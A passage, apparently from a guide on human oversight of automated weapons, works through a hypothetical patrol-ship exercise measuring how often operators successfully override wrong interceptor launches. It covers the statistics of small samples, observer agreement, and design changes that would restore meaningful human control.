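Human factors researchers have found similar gaps. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 reviews of how to measure whether people perceive what is going on, understand it and can anticipate what comes next. The reviews covered at least 477 studies. Most studies that compared the most popular self-rating scale with factual questions about the situation found no significant correlation between the two. One explanation is that people rate their confidence and workload rather than their awareness. People who do well on a task may also rate their awareness more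 highly afterwards, even if it was poor, which is why the staff on the patrol ship kept the outcomes secret.

Workload ratings have a related weakness. In a report for NASA, Yeh and Wickens found that competition between two tasks for the same mental resources affected these ratings less than it affected performance. An operator who has to watch two displays might therefore perform much worse without feeling much busier.

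The closest parallel to the patrol-ship exercise comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A person who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to feel less confident, and this explanation probably applies on a ship too. The percentage may differ there, because the participants had several minutes for each task and nobody's life depended on the result.

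Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's output worked better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect. However, people who generally rated themselves as more thorough weren't reliably more thorough than others. Staff could therefore compare an operator's rating of how carefully she checked a recommendation with her usual rating, but shouldn't use these ratings to rank operators.

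### Where the overrides failed

The logs and observers' notes divide the 13 failures in veto mode into six at noticing, two at deciding and five at taking effect. The operators noticed 14 of 20 errors, tried to stop 12 of those 14, and succeeded in 7 of those 12 attempts:

70% × 86% × 58% = 35%

More failures occurred at noticing than at any other step, but the last step had the lowest success rate. If the operators had noticed every error and the success rates of the other two steps had stayed the same, about 10 overrides would have taken effect. If every attempted override had worked, 12 would have taken effect. The difference is small for 20 events, but it's a reason to calculate the success rate of each step before deciding that noticing is the main problem.

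The staff then used replay interviews to find out why each override failed. In four of the six unnoticed events, the operator was dealing with another alert. In the other two, she looked at the object and took it for an enemy. In both failures to decide, the operator had taken the captain's order to change modes as a sign that the captain wanted the system left alone. In three of the five late overrides, the operator pressed stop as soon as she was sure. In the other two, she thought the system was still waiting for her approval, so she didn't hurry.

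The interviews also showed why some of the ratings were high. The console displayed "stop received" even when the interceptor had already launched. Nobody had told the operators the outcomes, so they believed that four of their five late commands had worked.

The staff had a second source of evidence about the confusion over modes. Eight times in each mode, they froze the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked several factual questions, including what the system would do if the operator stayed silent. All eight answers to that question were right in approval mode, but only five of eight in veto mode. Researchers call this technique a freeze probe. According to Moens and colleagues, the best-known version detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for questions asked while the task continued. Reviews differ on whether freezes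 disturb performance, so the patrol-ship staff avoided freezing the simulation near the planted errors.

Recording the steps separately also stops staff from mistaking activity for control. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 tasks with silent defects in this way. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65, examined a risk relevant to the task in 40, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it by this route in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means. Participants therefore did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks but fixed the defect in 39%. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time not typing, so an observer shouldn't assume that an operator who sits still has stopped paying attention.

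### Ratings and outcomes together

The staff can learn more by matching each rating to what happened in the same event. Here a rating of 5 or more is high, and failures include events in which the operator never tried to intervene. The counts are from veto mode.

| | Override took effect | Override failed |
|---|---|---|
| **High rating** | 6 events. The operator probably had control, if nobody helped her and the log shows time to spare. | 9 events. She was overconfident, or she could have acted but saw no reason to. |
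| **Low rating** | 1 event. The success was narrow or lucky, or she underestimates what she can do. | 4 events. She knows something is wrong and can often say what. |

The nine failures with high ratings are the most worrying, because an operator who thinks she has control won't ask for help or object to the shift. In four of them, she pressed stop too late and believed it had worked, so her rating was wrong. In the other five, she hadn't noticed the error. The statement "I could have stopped it" might still be true of some of these, if the evidence was on her screen with enough time left to act. If so, the override was available, and the staff should look into automation bias or attention instead. The log of what her screen displayed, and when, can show which failures she had time to stop.

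The four failures with low ratings are easier to investigate. They include both events in which the operator thought the captain wanted her to leave the system alone. If most failures had had low ratings, the staff would have had an early warning from the questionnaire and might have needed fewer observers.

A low rating after a successful override is also a reason to interview the operator. In the one such event, the operator stopped the launch with less than a second to spare. Her doubt is useful information because the log would record the same success if she had had ten seconds to spare. An operator who underestimates her ability is a different problem, since she may not try to override next time.

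The table would be misleading without the results from approval mode. In that mode, the staff counted 15 successes with high ratings, two successes with low ratings, two failures with high ratings and one failure with a low rating. Failures with high ratings rose from two in approval mode to nine in the mode shown in the table. The median rating was the same in both modes, so it did not reflect this increase.

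### How much 20 events can show

Even a perfectly run exercise leaves some doubt about the true success rate, because another 20 events might turn out differently. The approximate 95% interval is 64% to 95% for approval mode and 18% to 57% for veto mode. Each interval contains the rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the method used to calculate it should capture the true rate about 95% of the time.

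These figures come from the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The formula in many introductory textbooks would give 69% to 101% for approval mode, which has an impossible upper limit. For 20 successes out of 20, it would give a range of zero width, implying certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods on simulated results from AI model tests of 3 to 100 questions. The textbook formula usually produced ranges that were too narrow, while the Wilson method did well. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found the Wilson method reliable on the whole, although its coverage fell from the intended 95% to 89% in one extreme case.

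The intervals for the two modes don't overlap, and a rough interval for the drop between them runs from 20 to 70 percentage points. The staff can be fairly confident that this crew did worse in veto mode, but not that the drop was close to 50 points.

All these intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the 20 events were independent, when the same three operators handled all of them under the same captain. If an operator misunderstands the "stop received" message, she will probably fail every time it matters, and the staff will learn little from her fifth failure that they didn't learn from the first. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of grouping produced misleading intervals, and that the standard correction didn't fix the problem in small samples.

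A common rule of thumb shows how large the effect can be when several crews take part:

effective number of events = total events ÷ (1 + (events per crew − 1) × ρ)

The symbol ρ (rho) is the similarity of results within a crew, from 0 (no more alike than results from different crews) to 1 (identical). Suppose four crews each face five errors in veto mode and ρ is 0.3. The 20 events then give about as much information as nine independent ones, and the interval around 35% widens to roughly 13% to 66%. With a single crew, the staff can't estimate ρ, so their interval applies to that crew and can't be reliably extended to others. If they can run only 20 events, they would learn more about the fleet from ten crews with two events each, but less about each crew.

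After 20 successful overrides in a row, the staff can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 14%. If the rate were 14%, a crew would still have about a 5% chance of 20 straight successes (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the corresponding lower limit on the success rate as 86.1%.

The general formula appears in a technical report from JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory:

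Rⁿ = 1 − γ

R is the lowest success rate that the result supports, n is the number of tests without a failure, and γ is the confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5%, the staff need 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. With 58 events it is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048, so they need 59 successes in a row. If one override failed, they would need 93 events. These calculations also assume that the events are independent, so 59 successes by one crew would be much weaker evidence than one success by each of 59 crews.

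Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of patients. For 59 events, the result is 5.1%. The paper also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For an exercise, this means checking whether the planted errors were hard enough and whether anyone confirmed that the launch had stopped.

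### Order, practice and difficulty

The crew used veto mode second, so anything else that changed during the four days could also have affected the comparison. Practice can have a large effect. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. If the patrol-ship crew also learned to spot planted errors, veto mode is worse than it looks, because the crew had more practice by then. Tiredness would instead exaggerate the drop in veto mode. With only one crew, the staff could test for tiredness by returning to approval mode at the end and planting another ten errors. If the success rate recovered, tiredness would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

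The order of individual events may also matter. Participants in the programming study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but an operator who has just seen the software make an obvious mistake may be unusually alert for the next one. Staff should spread planted errors irregularly among the correct recommendations, with similar gaps in both modes, and save the debriefing until the end.

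The errors also have to be equally hard in the two modes. Dissanayake and colleagues designed six silent defects that seemed comparable in a pilot, but participants fixed one 75% of the time and another 8%. The patrol-ship staff therefore wrote their 40 errors in pairs, such as two friendly helicopters whose identities appeared equally late, and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to use in veto mode. This makes it unlikely that most of the hard errors end up in the same mode, though it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

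### Agreement between observers

The system can log when an operator presses stop, but an observer has to judge whether she noticed a problem. Two observers therefore separately reviewed the recordings of all 20 planted errors in veto mode. Each marked 14 as noticed, and they agreed on 18 of the 20.

Agreement of 90% sounds better than it is, because two people who marked 70% of events as noticed at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

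κ = (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the programming study, two researchers who classified participants' messages and tests agreed on 75% of a sample. Their kappa was 0.63, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses.

The staff should report how much the observers' disagreement could change the results. The first two observers marked the same 13 events as noticed, and each marked one more that the other didn't. A third observer, who didn't know how the events ended, settled the two disputed cases and left the total at 14, but those decisions could have put it anywhere from 13 to 15. The count of seven effective overrides comes from the system log, so the disagreement doesn't affect it.

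Observers agree less when rating a person's overall awareness. Moens and colleagues report that ratings of situation awareness tended to be less consistent than ratings of other skills, such as teamwork. It's safer to ask observers to record what they see or hear, such as "she opened the track's details at second 9".

### A parallel record for agency

The figures so far are about stopping launches and don't show whether the crew still formed its own judgement about what to defend. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes an effective overseer as someone with the means to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the right motivation. A working stop command provides only the means to intervene.

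The staff therefore kept a second record, from the planning meetings between engagements. At 12 points in each mode, the crew had to decide which ships to protect and how many interceptors to hold back. The staff asked the crew for its plan before showing it the software's plan.

| Planning record | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Crew had its own plan before seeing the software's | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
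| Crew looked for evidence about an option the software hadn't offered | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Crew gave a reason for agreeing that someone else could check | 8 of 10 agreements | 4 of 11 agreements |
| Crew changed the software's goals after the mission changed | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The third row is based on *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends asking people to explain agreement as well as disagreement, and checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. A checkable reason here is one like "the northern ship has no working radar", not "the software is usually right".

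In this example, the crew's agency declined along with its ability to override, but a crew can keep one without the other. Another crew might stop 19 of 20 wrong launches and have its own plan only twice in 12 meetings. That crew is good at catching errors within a plan that the software effectively chose. Combining the two records would hide this, so the staff should report them side by side. The planning counts are even smaller than the override counts, and the fall from three out of three to one out of three could easily be chance.

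The staff still need this record if they ask people whether they felt in charge. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes experiments in which people didn't instinctively feel that they had caused the outcomes of commands they gave to a computer, although they judged themselves responsible under certain conditions. A captain could therefore sincerely accept responsibility for a plan without having had much influence on it. The staff can use separate questions to ask whether people felt they had caused an outcome and whether they consider themselves responsible for it.

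### When the evidence conflicts

The operator's ratings, the observer's notes and the log will sometimes conflict. The staff should decide in advance which source to rely on for each question, or they may be tempted to choose whichever one supports the most convenient answer.

- For whether an override took effect, the launcher's log decides, provided that the staff tested it beforehand and synchronized the clocks. A high rating never turns a failure into a success.
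- For whether the operator noticed a problem, what she did or said before the outcome decides. If she says later that she had doubts, the staff look for a trace of them, such as a request for more data. Without one, they leave the event as "not noticed" and record her account beside it.
- For what she believed about the mode or her authority, her own account decides, even if the written orders contradict it. The contradiction is a separate finding.
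- For why an override failed, no single source decides. An explanation from an interview is a hypothesis, and the staff can test it by changing that one condition and running a similar event again.

If the log is missing or the clocks don't match, the outcome is unknown. The staff should then calculate the success rate twice, counting unknown outcomes first as failures and then as successes. Suppose the log had failed for two of the seven effective overrides in veto mode. The success rate would be 25% if those two were counted as failures and 35% if they were counted as successes, and the conclusion would be the same. If the two rates would lead to different conclusions, the staff need more events.

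### Pass marks

Before the first recommendation, the patrol-ship staff wrote down that at least 90% of wrong launches should be stoppable in every mode the ship uses. They and the captain chose this figure based on how many friendly aircraft fly in the area. The staff also set a limit of nine needless overrides per 60 correct recommendations, so that nobody could pass by refusing everything.

The staff allowed three results. A mode passes if the evidence rules out a success rate below 90%, fails if it rules out a rate of 90% or more, and otherwise remains undecided. When they wrote these rules down, they found that no crew could pass with the planned 20 events, because even 20 successes would rule out only rates below 86%. According to Collins's tables, passing would take 29 events with no failures or 46 with one. The staff still used 20 because they mainly wanted to find out whether the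 shift was dangerous, and 20 events can be enough to detect a large problem.

They also listed every measure they would report. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised a review of situation awareness and performance for selecting results by whether they were statistically significant, which makes effects look larger than they are. Staff running an exercise with 15 measures could select results in the same way. One of the 15 may well change by chance, and it will look impressive if the report leaves out the other 14.

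By these rules, veto mode fails because even the wider interval, 13% to 66%, is far below 90%. That interval came from the example with four crews, so the verdict applies only to this crew until others have tried the same events. Approval mode is undecided because its interval, 64% to 95%, includes rates above and below 90%. The staff agreed on 90% before they knew the score, so 85% is not a pass, even if the captain wants to call it one.

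## Design changes when an override is blocked

The patrol ship's crew failed to stop 13 of 20 wrong launches in veto mode, for several reasons, so no single change would fix the mode. The staff have to match each change to a cause, and the cause is easy to get wrong. For example, Navy investigators blamed stress and expectation for the belief aboard the USS Vincennes that the airliner was descending, which suggests a need for better training. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, blames an overly complex display, which suggests a need for a better screen.

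| What blocked the override | Change | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the problem | Better alerts, or fewer systems per person | Long-standing research on attention, mostly outside weapons | False alarms, or more operators |
| The operator misunderstood it | Show independent evidence and the system's uncertainty | Mixed results in experiments | Reading time, and possibly misplaced trust |
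| Time was too short | Slow the pace, hold on silence, or let delegated authority expire | Timing calculations and expert advice | Missed interceptions |
| The operator lacked authority, or thought so | Give permission to stop launches beforehand | Reasoning from the time a call takes | More needless overrides |
| The link failed | Set a safe fallback | Civilian and space standards | An enemy can trigger it by jamming |
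| The system resumed its earlier plan | Keep a refusal in force until a person lifts it | Safety rules for industrial robots | A mistaken refusal lasts longer |
| People expected blame for refusing | Change orders, paperwork and training | Expert opinion | Commanders' time, and some delay |

### How much each change could gain

The staff can estimate the maximum benefit of a change before making it. In veto mode, making every attempted override effective would have raised the number of wrong launches stopped from 7 to 12, and making sure that the operators noticed every error would have raised it to about 10. Clearer orders that removed only the two failures to decide would have raised it to about 8.

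Together, the two larger improvements give about 17 of 20 (20 × 12/14). That equals the result in approval mode but is still below the crew's 90% target, so the crew would also have to address the failures to decide.

These figures are upper limits, because no alert catches everything. The estimate for noticing is probably also too generous, because an operator who needs a second alert to notice an error will tend to notice it late and may then press stop too late.

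Partial fixes are more realistic. Suppose the five late commands took effect 2, 4, 5, 8 and 14 seconds after launch. Delaying each launch by ten seconds would have let four of them take effect in time, for a total of 11. But a drone flying at 50 metres per second would get 500 metres closer to the ship during the delay. The staff could reduce this risk by letting the operator end the delay early when she is sure that the target is hostile.

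### Alerts and the number of systems per person

In four of the six unnoticed events, the operator was busy with another alert and might have noticed a more conspicuous warning. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and US aviation regulators. One US aviation rule requires warnings to use at least two senses, so the ship's console could add a tone to the flashing marker.

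But if the tone sounded for all 80 recommendations, the operator would soon ignore it. It should sound only when something sets a recommendation apart, such as two sensors disagreeing about the target's identity.

Alerts also can't keep a bored person attentive for hours. Puscas reports that people who only supervise a machine can't sustain their vigilance. She describes a suggestion from the UK defence ministry's concepts centre that operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher she interviewed, stressed giving operators meaningful tasks. On the patrol ship, the operator could identify each approaching aircraft herself before the software recommends anything. This would keep her occupied and give her own judgement to compare with the software's recommendation.

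People pay less attention to dependable software, so an upgrade that halves the number of wrong recommendations could also lower the share of them that the crew catches. Puscas calls this the automation conundrum.

If workload blocked the override, a second operator may help more than a better alert. If alerts arrive every 15 seconds, two operators who take turns have 30 seconds for each one, more than the 21 they need. They also need a clear rule about who handles what, or each may assume the other is dealing with the helicopter.

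### Evidence that the operator can check

In the other two unnoticed events, the operator looked at the object and took it for an enemy, so a louder alarm would not have helped. She needed a fact the software had not used, such as a flight plan showing a friendly helicopter due in the area.

The system should also notify the operator when a problem exceeds its capability. A NASA standard in Mavridou and colleagues' collection requires this of decision aids. Only 3 of the 361 requirements concern this kind of limit, compared with 49 on decision support in general.

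The drone selection experiments gave mixed results on whether people use explanations to find mistakes, and a common objection is that explanations make people trust a wrong answer more. Puscas considers efforts to make AI explainable important, but warns that they add complexity that can compromise human control. Simpler screens aren't a complete answer either. She reports that many specialists think such screens hide complexity instead of reducing it.

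The objection applies most strongly to displays that only justify the recommendation. A message such as "92% match with a hostile drone" gives the operator a reason to agree, while the flight plan lets her discover that the software is wrong. Staff should test any new display with both correct and wrong recommendations. If operators accept more of both, the display has increased their trust in the software without improving their ability to tell when it is wrong.

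### Slowing down, holding on silence and expiry

Commanders can sometimes allow more time for each decision by asking for fewer decisions per hour. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit recommends limiting the overall speed of decisions and having several operators review targeting decisions. Extra reviewers use up some of the time gained by slowing down, so they suit a planning room better than a ship under attack.

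Another option is to hold the launch when the operator is silent, which returns that launch to approval mode. In the earlier example of 100 unanswered recommendations, this prevents 5 wrong attacks and loses 95 correct ones. It is worth doing only if one wrong attack is at least 19 times as harmful as one missed correct attack. An officer choosing targets in a city could easily judge a wrong attack to be that harmful.

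In missile defence, a ship that holds fire when no operator input arrives can lose everyone aboard. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives defence against hypersonic missiles as a case in which events may move too fast for real-time intervention. This is a sound objection to holding fire against such threats, but it doesn't justify launching at everything else without operator input. A ship could hold fire on slow objects and launch automatically only at those flying faster than any friendly aircraft in the area.

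That rule should rely on the target's measured speed, not on the software's label for it. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the jet as a missile, so an exception for "missiles" would have covered it.

Delegated authority can also be set to expire. The system could return from veto mode to approval mode after ten minutes, or sooner if a ferry enters the area, so the captain doesn't have to remember to cancel it. Expiry gives the operator no extra time for any one launch, but it limits how long a mistaken switch to veto mode can do harm. Because the authority could expire in the middle of an attack, the console should warn the captain a minute beforehand and allow a renewal, with the reason recorded.

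Operators lose some time because they are confused about the mode. In two of the five late overrides, the operator thought the system was waiting for her approval. NASA's standard requires notice of mode changes in safety-critical operations, and US aviation guidance says the system should indicate whether it or the operator is expected to act. "Launching in 12 seconds unless you stop it" does both, unlike "track 7 selected". The staff should also replace the misleading "stop received" message with one that shows whether the launch has stopped. This change wouldn't have made the late overrides succeed, but the operators would have known that veto mode was failing.

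### Permission to stop, and the price of refusing

In the track 7 example, the operator spent 12 seconds on the phone asking for permission that she already had. Stopping a launch is reversible but restarting one is dangerous, so a standing order could state that any operator may stop any launch without asking and that only the captain may restart it. The argument for this order is that it would save time, but the staff would still have to check the number of needless overrides. The crew made three in veto mode, well under the limit of nine, so there is some room for more.

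The two failures to decide are even easier to remedy. Both operators took the captain's order to change modes as a sign that they should leave the system alone. The captain could add "Keep stopping anything you doubt" to that order.

A sentence won't be enough if people have seen colleagues suffer for refusing. The unit should require the same paperwork for approvals as for refusals, and stop counting a justified refusal as a delay in its performance figures. Commanders also need practice, so an exercise can include a refusal that is reasonable on the evidence but turns out to be mistaken, and observers can see how the commander treats the operator afterwards. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends continuous training in questioning AI output, including in ambiguous cases and system failures, and describes training in how people interact with AI as particularly vital for senior decision-makers.

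### Lost links and refusals that last

When a link fails, the system needs a fallback that someone chose in advance. Mavridou and colleagues found 18 requirements for a safe mode, in which a robot takes protective action, for example when its operator can no longer command it. A warehouse robot can stop, but a drone in flight can't, and a ship's gun that stops firing may leave the crew defenceless.

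If a weapon turns back when it loses contact, an enemy who learns this can easily defeat it by cutting the link. A narrower fallback would let the weapon continue against a target that a person has already approved but not choose a new one. This is still a compromise, because nobody can call off the approved attack if civilians arrive. Exercise staff should cut the link both before and after approval to see what the weapon does.

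A stop command can also work at first and then lose its effect. Suppose the operator refuses the launch at track 7, the sensors briefly lose the helicopter, and the software finds it again as track 12. If the refusal applied only to the old number, the countdown starts again. An ISO standard for industrial robots sets a useful precedent by requiring a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace before a robot resumes autonomous operation after certain failures. On the ship, a refusal should apply to the object and the surrounding area until a person lifts it. A real attacker nearby might benefit from the refusal, so a person must be able to lift it quickly.

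Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make refusal part of a system's structure. They wrote in response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models, and their main concern is that a supplier could end up setting the limits of what an army can do. They propose four properties:

- Outputs are contestable, so authorised people can reject them without disrupting the rest of the work.
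- People can trace which model, version, data and rules shaped an output.
- Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go to a higher level of review.
- Outputs are non-self-executing, meaning that they can't directly trigger an attack or another action with serious consequences.

In the proposed design, the supplier's model produces recommendations, a separate layer under state control checks them, and only authorised people can turn them into action. On the patrol ship, this would let the software recommend an interceptor for track 7 but not launch it. The design would therefore replace veto mode for launches rather than fix it.

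Contestability is useful in either mode. If refusing one target forces a crew to rebuild its whole defence plan, operators will hesitate to refuse, so the software should be able to remove that target and keep the rest of the plan. However, sending doubtful cases to a higher level could use up the spare time in a 30-second engagement. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they did not test the design with a crew. They also point out that a system that stops whenever its model is unavailable is safer than one that carries on unchecked, but is still fragile if nothing can take over the work.

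### Team design patterns

Sometimes changing the screen isn't enough, and the staff need to change how people and machines divide the work. Researchers at TNO describe reusable ways to do this, which they call team design patterns. Their 2023 chapter applies several of them to a surveillance drone that may come across civilians. Flying lower gives a better view of the area but leaves the civilians less privacy, and the researchers want a person to choose the altitude.

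In the takeover pattern, an operator watches the drone fly itself and decides its altitude when civilians appear. She needs a working link, enough attention to notice the civilians and enough time to take over. In the prior-control pattern, she sets a rule before the mission that forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone applies it. She no longer has to watch, but the drone must recognise civilians and she must have anticipated the situations that matter. In a combined pattern, she sets the rule beforehand and can reconsider it at the last moment.

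If an exercise shows that operators often miss the civilians, prior control can help because operators no longer need to notice them, but it requires operators to have more foresight. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar case in which this fails. An operator plans a low route over a village that avoids its sacred buildings, but the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody had planned for. The drone follows its instructions exactly, but the operator has lost control of the decision that mattered.

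Their 2025 paper sorts control into five patterns, from the simplest to the most demanding:

| Pattern | The drone over the village | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| One person in real time | An operator steers or steps in | Awareness of the current situation |
| Several people in real time | A pilot, a camera operator and an analyst share the work | Good communication between them |
| Detailed instructions beforehand | The operator sets the exact route | Accurate expectations of the village |
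| A goal set beforehand | The operator asks for pictures and the drone plans the route | Accurate expectations, plus an understanding of how the drone plans |
| Human-machine teaming | The drone and operator coordinate when necessary | Justified trust, built up over time |

In that paper, the researchers judged that AI was not yet good enough at teamwork for the last pattern. They advise moving to a more complex pattern only for a compelling reason, such as a lost link, because more complex patterns are harder to test and make responsibility harder to assign. According to the earlier chapter, the patterns support control but don't guarantee it. The labels are most useful for helping the staff decide what to test next. A crew that changes from takeover to prior control should face unforeseen events like the funeral, as well as more tests of reaction time.

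### Adjustable autonomy

Adjustable autonomy means that the machine's authority rises or falls with conditions during a mission. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled it with this rule:

change in authority = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T is the operator's trust in the machine, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. k₁, k₂ and k₃ are their weights. Trust and a shared picture increase the machine's authority, and uncertainty reduces it.

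The rule seems sensible, but in the published example uncertainty only weakly limits the machine's authority. Trust starts at 0.40, the shared picture at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The machine's authority therefore rises by 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, even though the researchers describe the uncertainty as elevated. With trust and the shared picture unchanged, uncertainty would have to reach about 1.07, three times its actual level, to stop the rise.

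Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The machine's authority rose cautiously for half an hour, then trust collapsed and it abruptly lost that authority. Their score for whether the military advantage outweighed the harm to civilians was positive for only 44% of the hour, which they treat as a reason to delay, abort or replan the attack. The simulation used equations and no human participants, so it doesn't show how a staff would behave. Withdrawing authority abruptly could be dangerous with a real crew, who would suddenly have to take back all the work.

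It's also unclear whether a machine should have more or less autonomy when its operator is overloaded. In this model, a heavy workload reduces the machine's authority and slows the arrival of new tasks. US aviation guidance in Mavridou and colleagues' collection recommends the opposite for authority, with automation helping most when workload is highest. Reducing autonomy is reasonable if the commander can slow the work down, but if an enemy sets the pace, it gives a struggling operator even more to approve. On the patrol ship, the machine could take over more of the tracking and sorting while the launch decision stays in approval mode.

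In *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose giving people a larger role in high-risk situations and allowing more autonomy when time is short. Missile defence near an airliner is both high-risk and urgent, so it is unclear how the rule would apply. They have not tested the proposal, which also includes mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation.

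Critics of such checkpoints say that people will click through them. A virtual-reality trial by van Diggelen and colleagues, in which eight soldiers worked with simulated robot dogs, illustrates the problem. Some of the soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions to get it. The researchers responded by adding a requirement to limit the communication load.

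Operators are less likely to confirm recommendations out of habit when only some require a check. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the operator has to confirm all of them, one check in 100 involves an error. If the system requires confirmation only when its sensors disagree, there might be 100 checks that include 8 of the errors, or one in every 12 or 13. The other two errors would go through without a check, so the staff would have to decide whether better attention to the 100 is worth missing those two.

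### Retesting with fresh events

After changing the system, the staff need to plant new errors. An operator who missed a helicopter last week will remember it, especially after a replay interview. The designers also know the old events and may have built an alert that works for that helicopter but not for one approaching from another direction. The old events are still worth running after each update to check that known faults haven't returned, but they shouldn't count towards the new success rate.

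The retest should include new errors, both of the kind that caused the original failure and of other kinds, because a fix for one problem can create another. A louder alert about one target may distract the operator from another target. Permission to stop without asking may increase needless overrides, so the retest also needs correct recommendations.

Even with fresh events, a small test can give misleading results. If the crew stops 12 of 20 wrong launches after the change, compared with 7 of 20 before, the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 35% to 60%, the staff would need about 60 events with each version, even if every event were independent. Some crews should keep the old version for comparison.

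With so few events, the staff probably can't test every change separately. It makes sense to introduce the easy ones together, such as the new order, the corrected message and the clearer mode display, and then test whether veto mode has become acceptable. If it has, the staff may not need to know which change helped most. A change that takes a lot of resources, such as a second operator on every watch, is worth testing separately.

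Retesting continues after the system enters service. The AutoPractices toolkit divides a system's life into nine stages, from the decisions made before development to its review, reuse or retirement, and recommends tests after updates. It notes that systems that learn during use go through "tiny AI lifecycles". Wei and Shu add that armed forces need the power to keep or return to an old version when a supplier updates its model. A success rate should always be reported with the version number of the software that produced it.

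The toolkit also explains why some faults are hard to repair at this point. Its first stage, before anyone builds anything, includes decisions about how people can intervene, how much risk is acceptable and how much information the screen shows. If the launcher has no way to report that it has stopped, new wording on the console won't help. The toolkit is a good list of things to try, but it collects its contributors' advice and does not measure how much each practice improves control, so the staff still have to find out whether the practices work.

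### When no change restores the override

Even with every feasible design change, the operator will sometimes be too late to override the system. The commander then has to rely on limits set in advance or stop using that mode.

Prior control needs conditions in which a wrong launch is unlikely or does little harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open water, against fast missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less dangerous. The researchers accept that no such conditions exist for some weapons, and that nobody should use those weapons.

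The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a harder case because once launched, it can search for enemy radars for up to two hours and attack without further human action. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) argue that its user can still have control, because the weapon looks for a specific radar signal, the time limit restricts how far ahead the user must predict, and it isn't meant for unpredictable places such as cities. They reject the same argument for a fictional drone that hunts people using a photograph of a face, since its operator could hardly foresee how it would treat lookalikes, hidden faces or bystanders.

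The reasoning on the Harpy depends on the user's predictions being right, and much can change in two hours. Exercise staff can test these predictions by asking the user to list beforehand what could enter the area, then introducing events that a separate team considers plausible. If the user repeatedly fails to foresee them, the staff should shorten the time or shrink the area and test again.

On the patrol ship, the captain could allow veto mode only when the airspace is closed to friendly aircraft and someone has confirmed that none remain. A wrong launch would then be more likely to waste an interceptor than to kill a pilot. The permission should end as soon as a friendly aircraft requests entry, and the staff should test whether the system leaves veto mode before the aircraft arrives.

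If friendly aircraft have to fly there, the captain should return to approval mode and accept that some drones may get through when alerts come too quickly for one operator. The captain can add a second operator, move the ship or ask another vessel for help. In case none of these is possible and an attack is too fast for approval, a commander with the authority to accept either risk should decide before the ship sails whether to endanger the ship or the aircraft. Any order that permits veto mode under those conditions should state that the operator can't be expected to stop the first launch, so that she doesn't take the blame for a decision she had no time to make.
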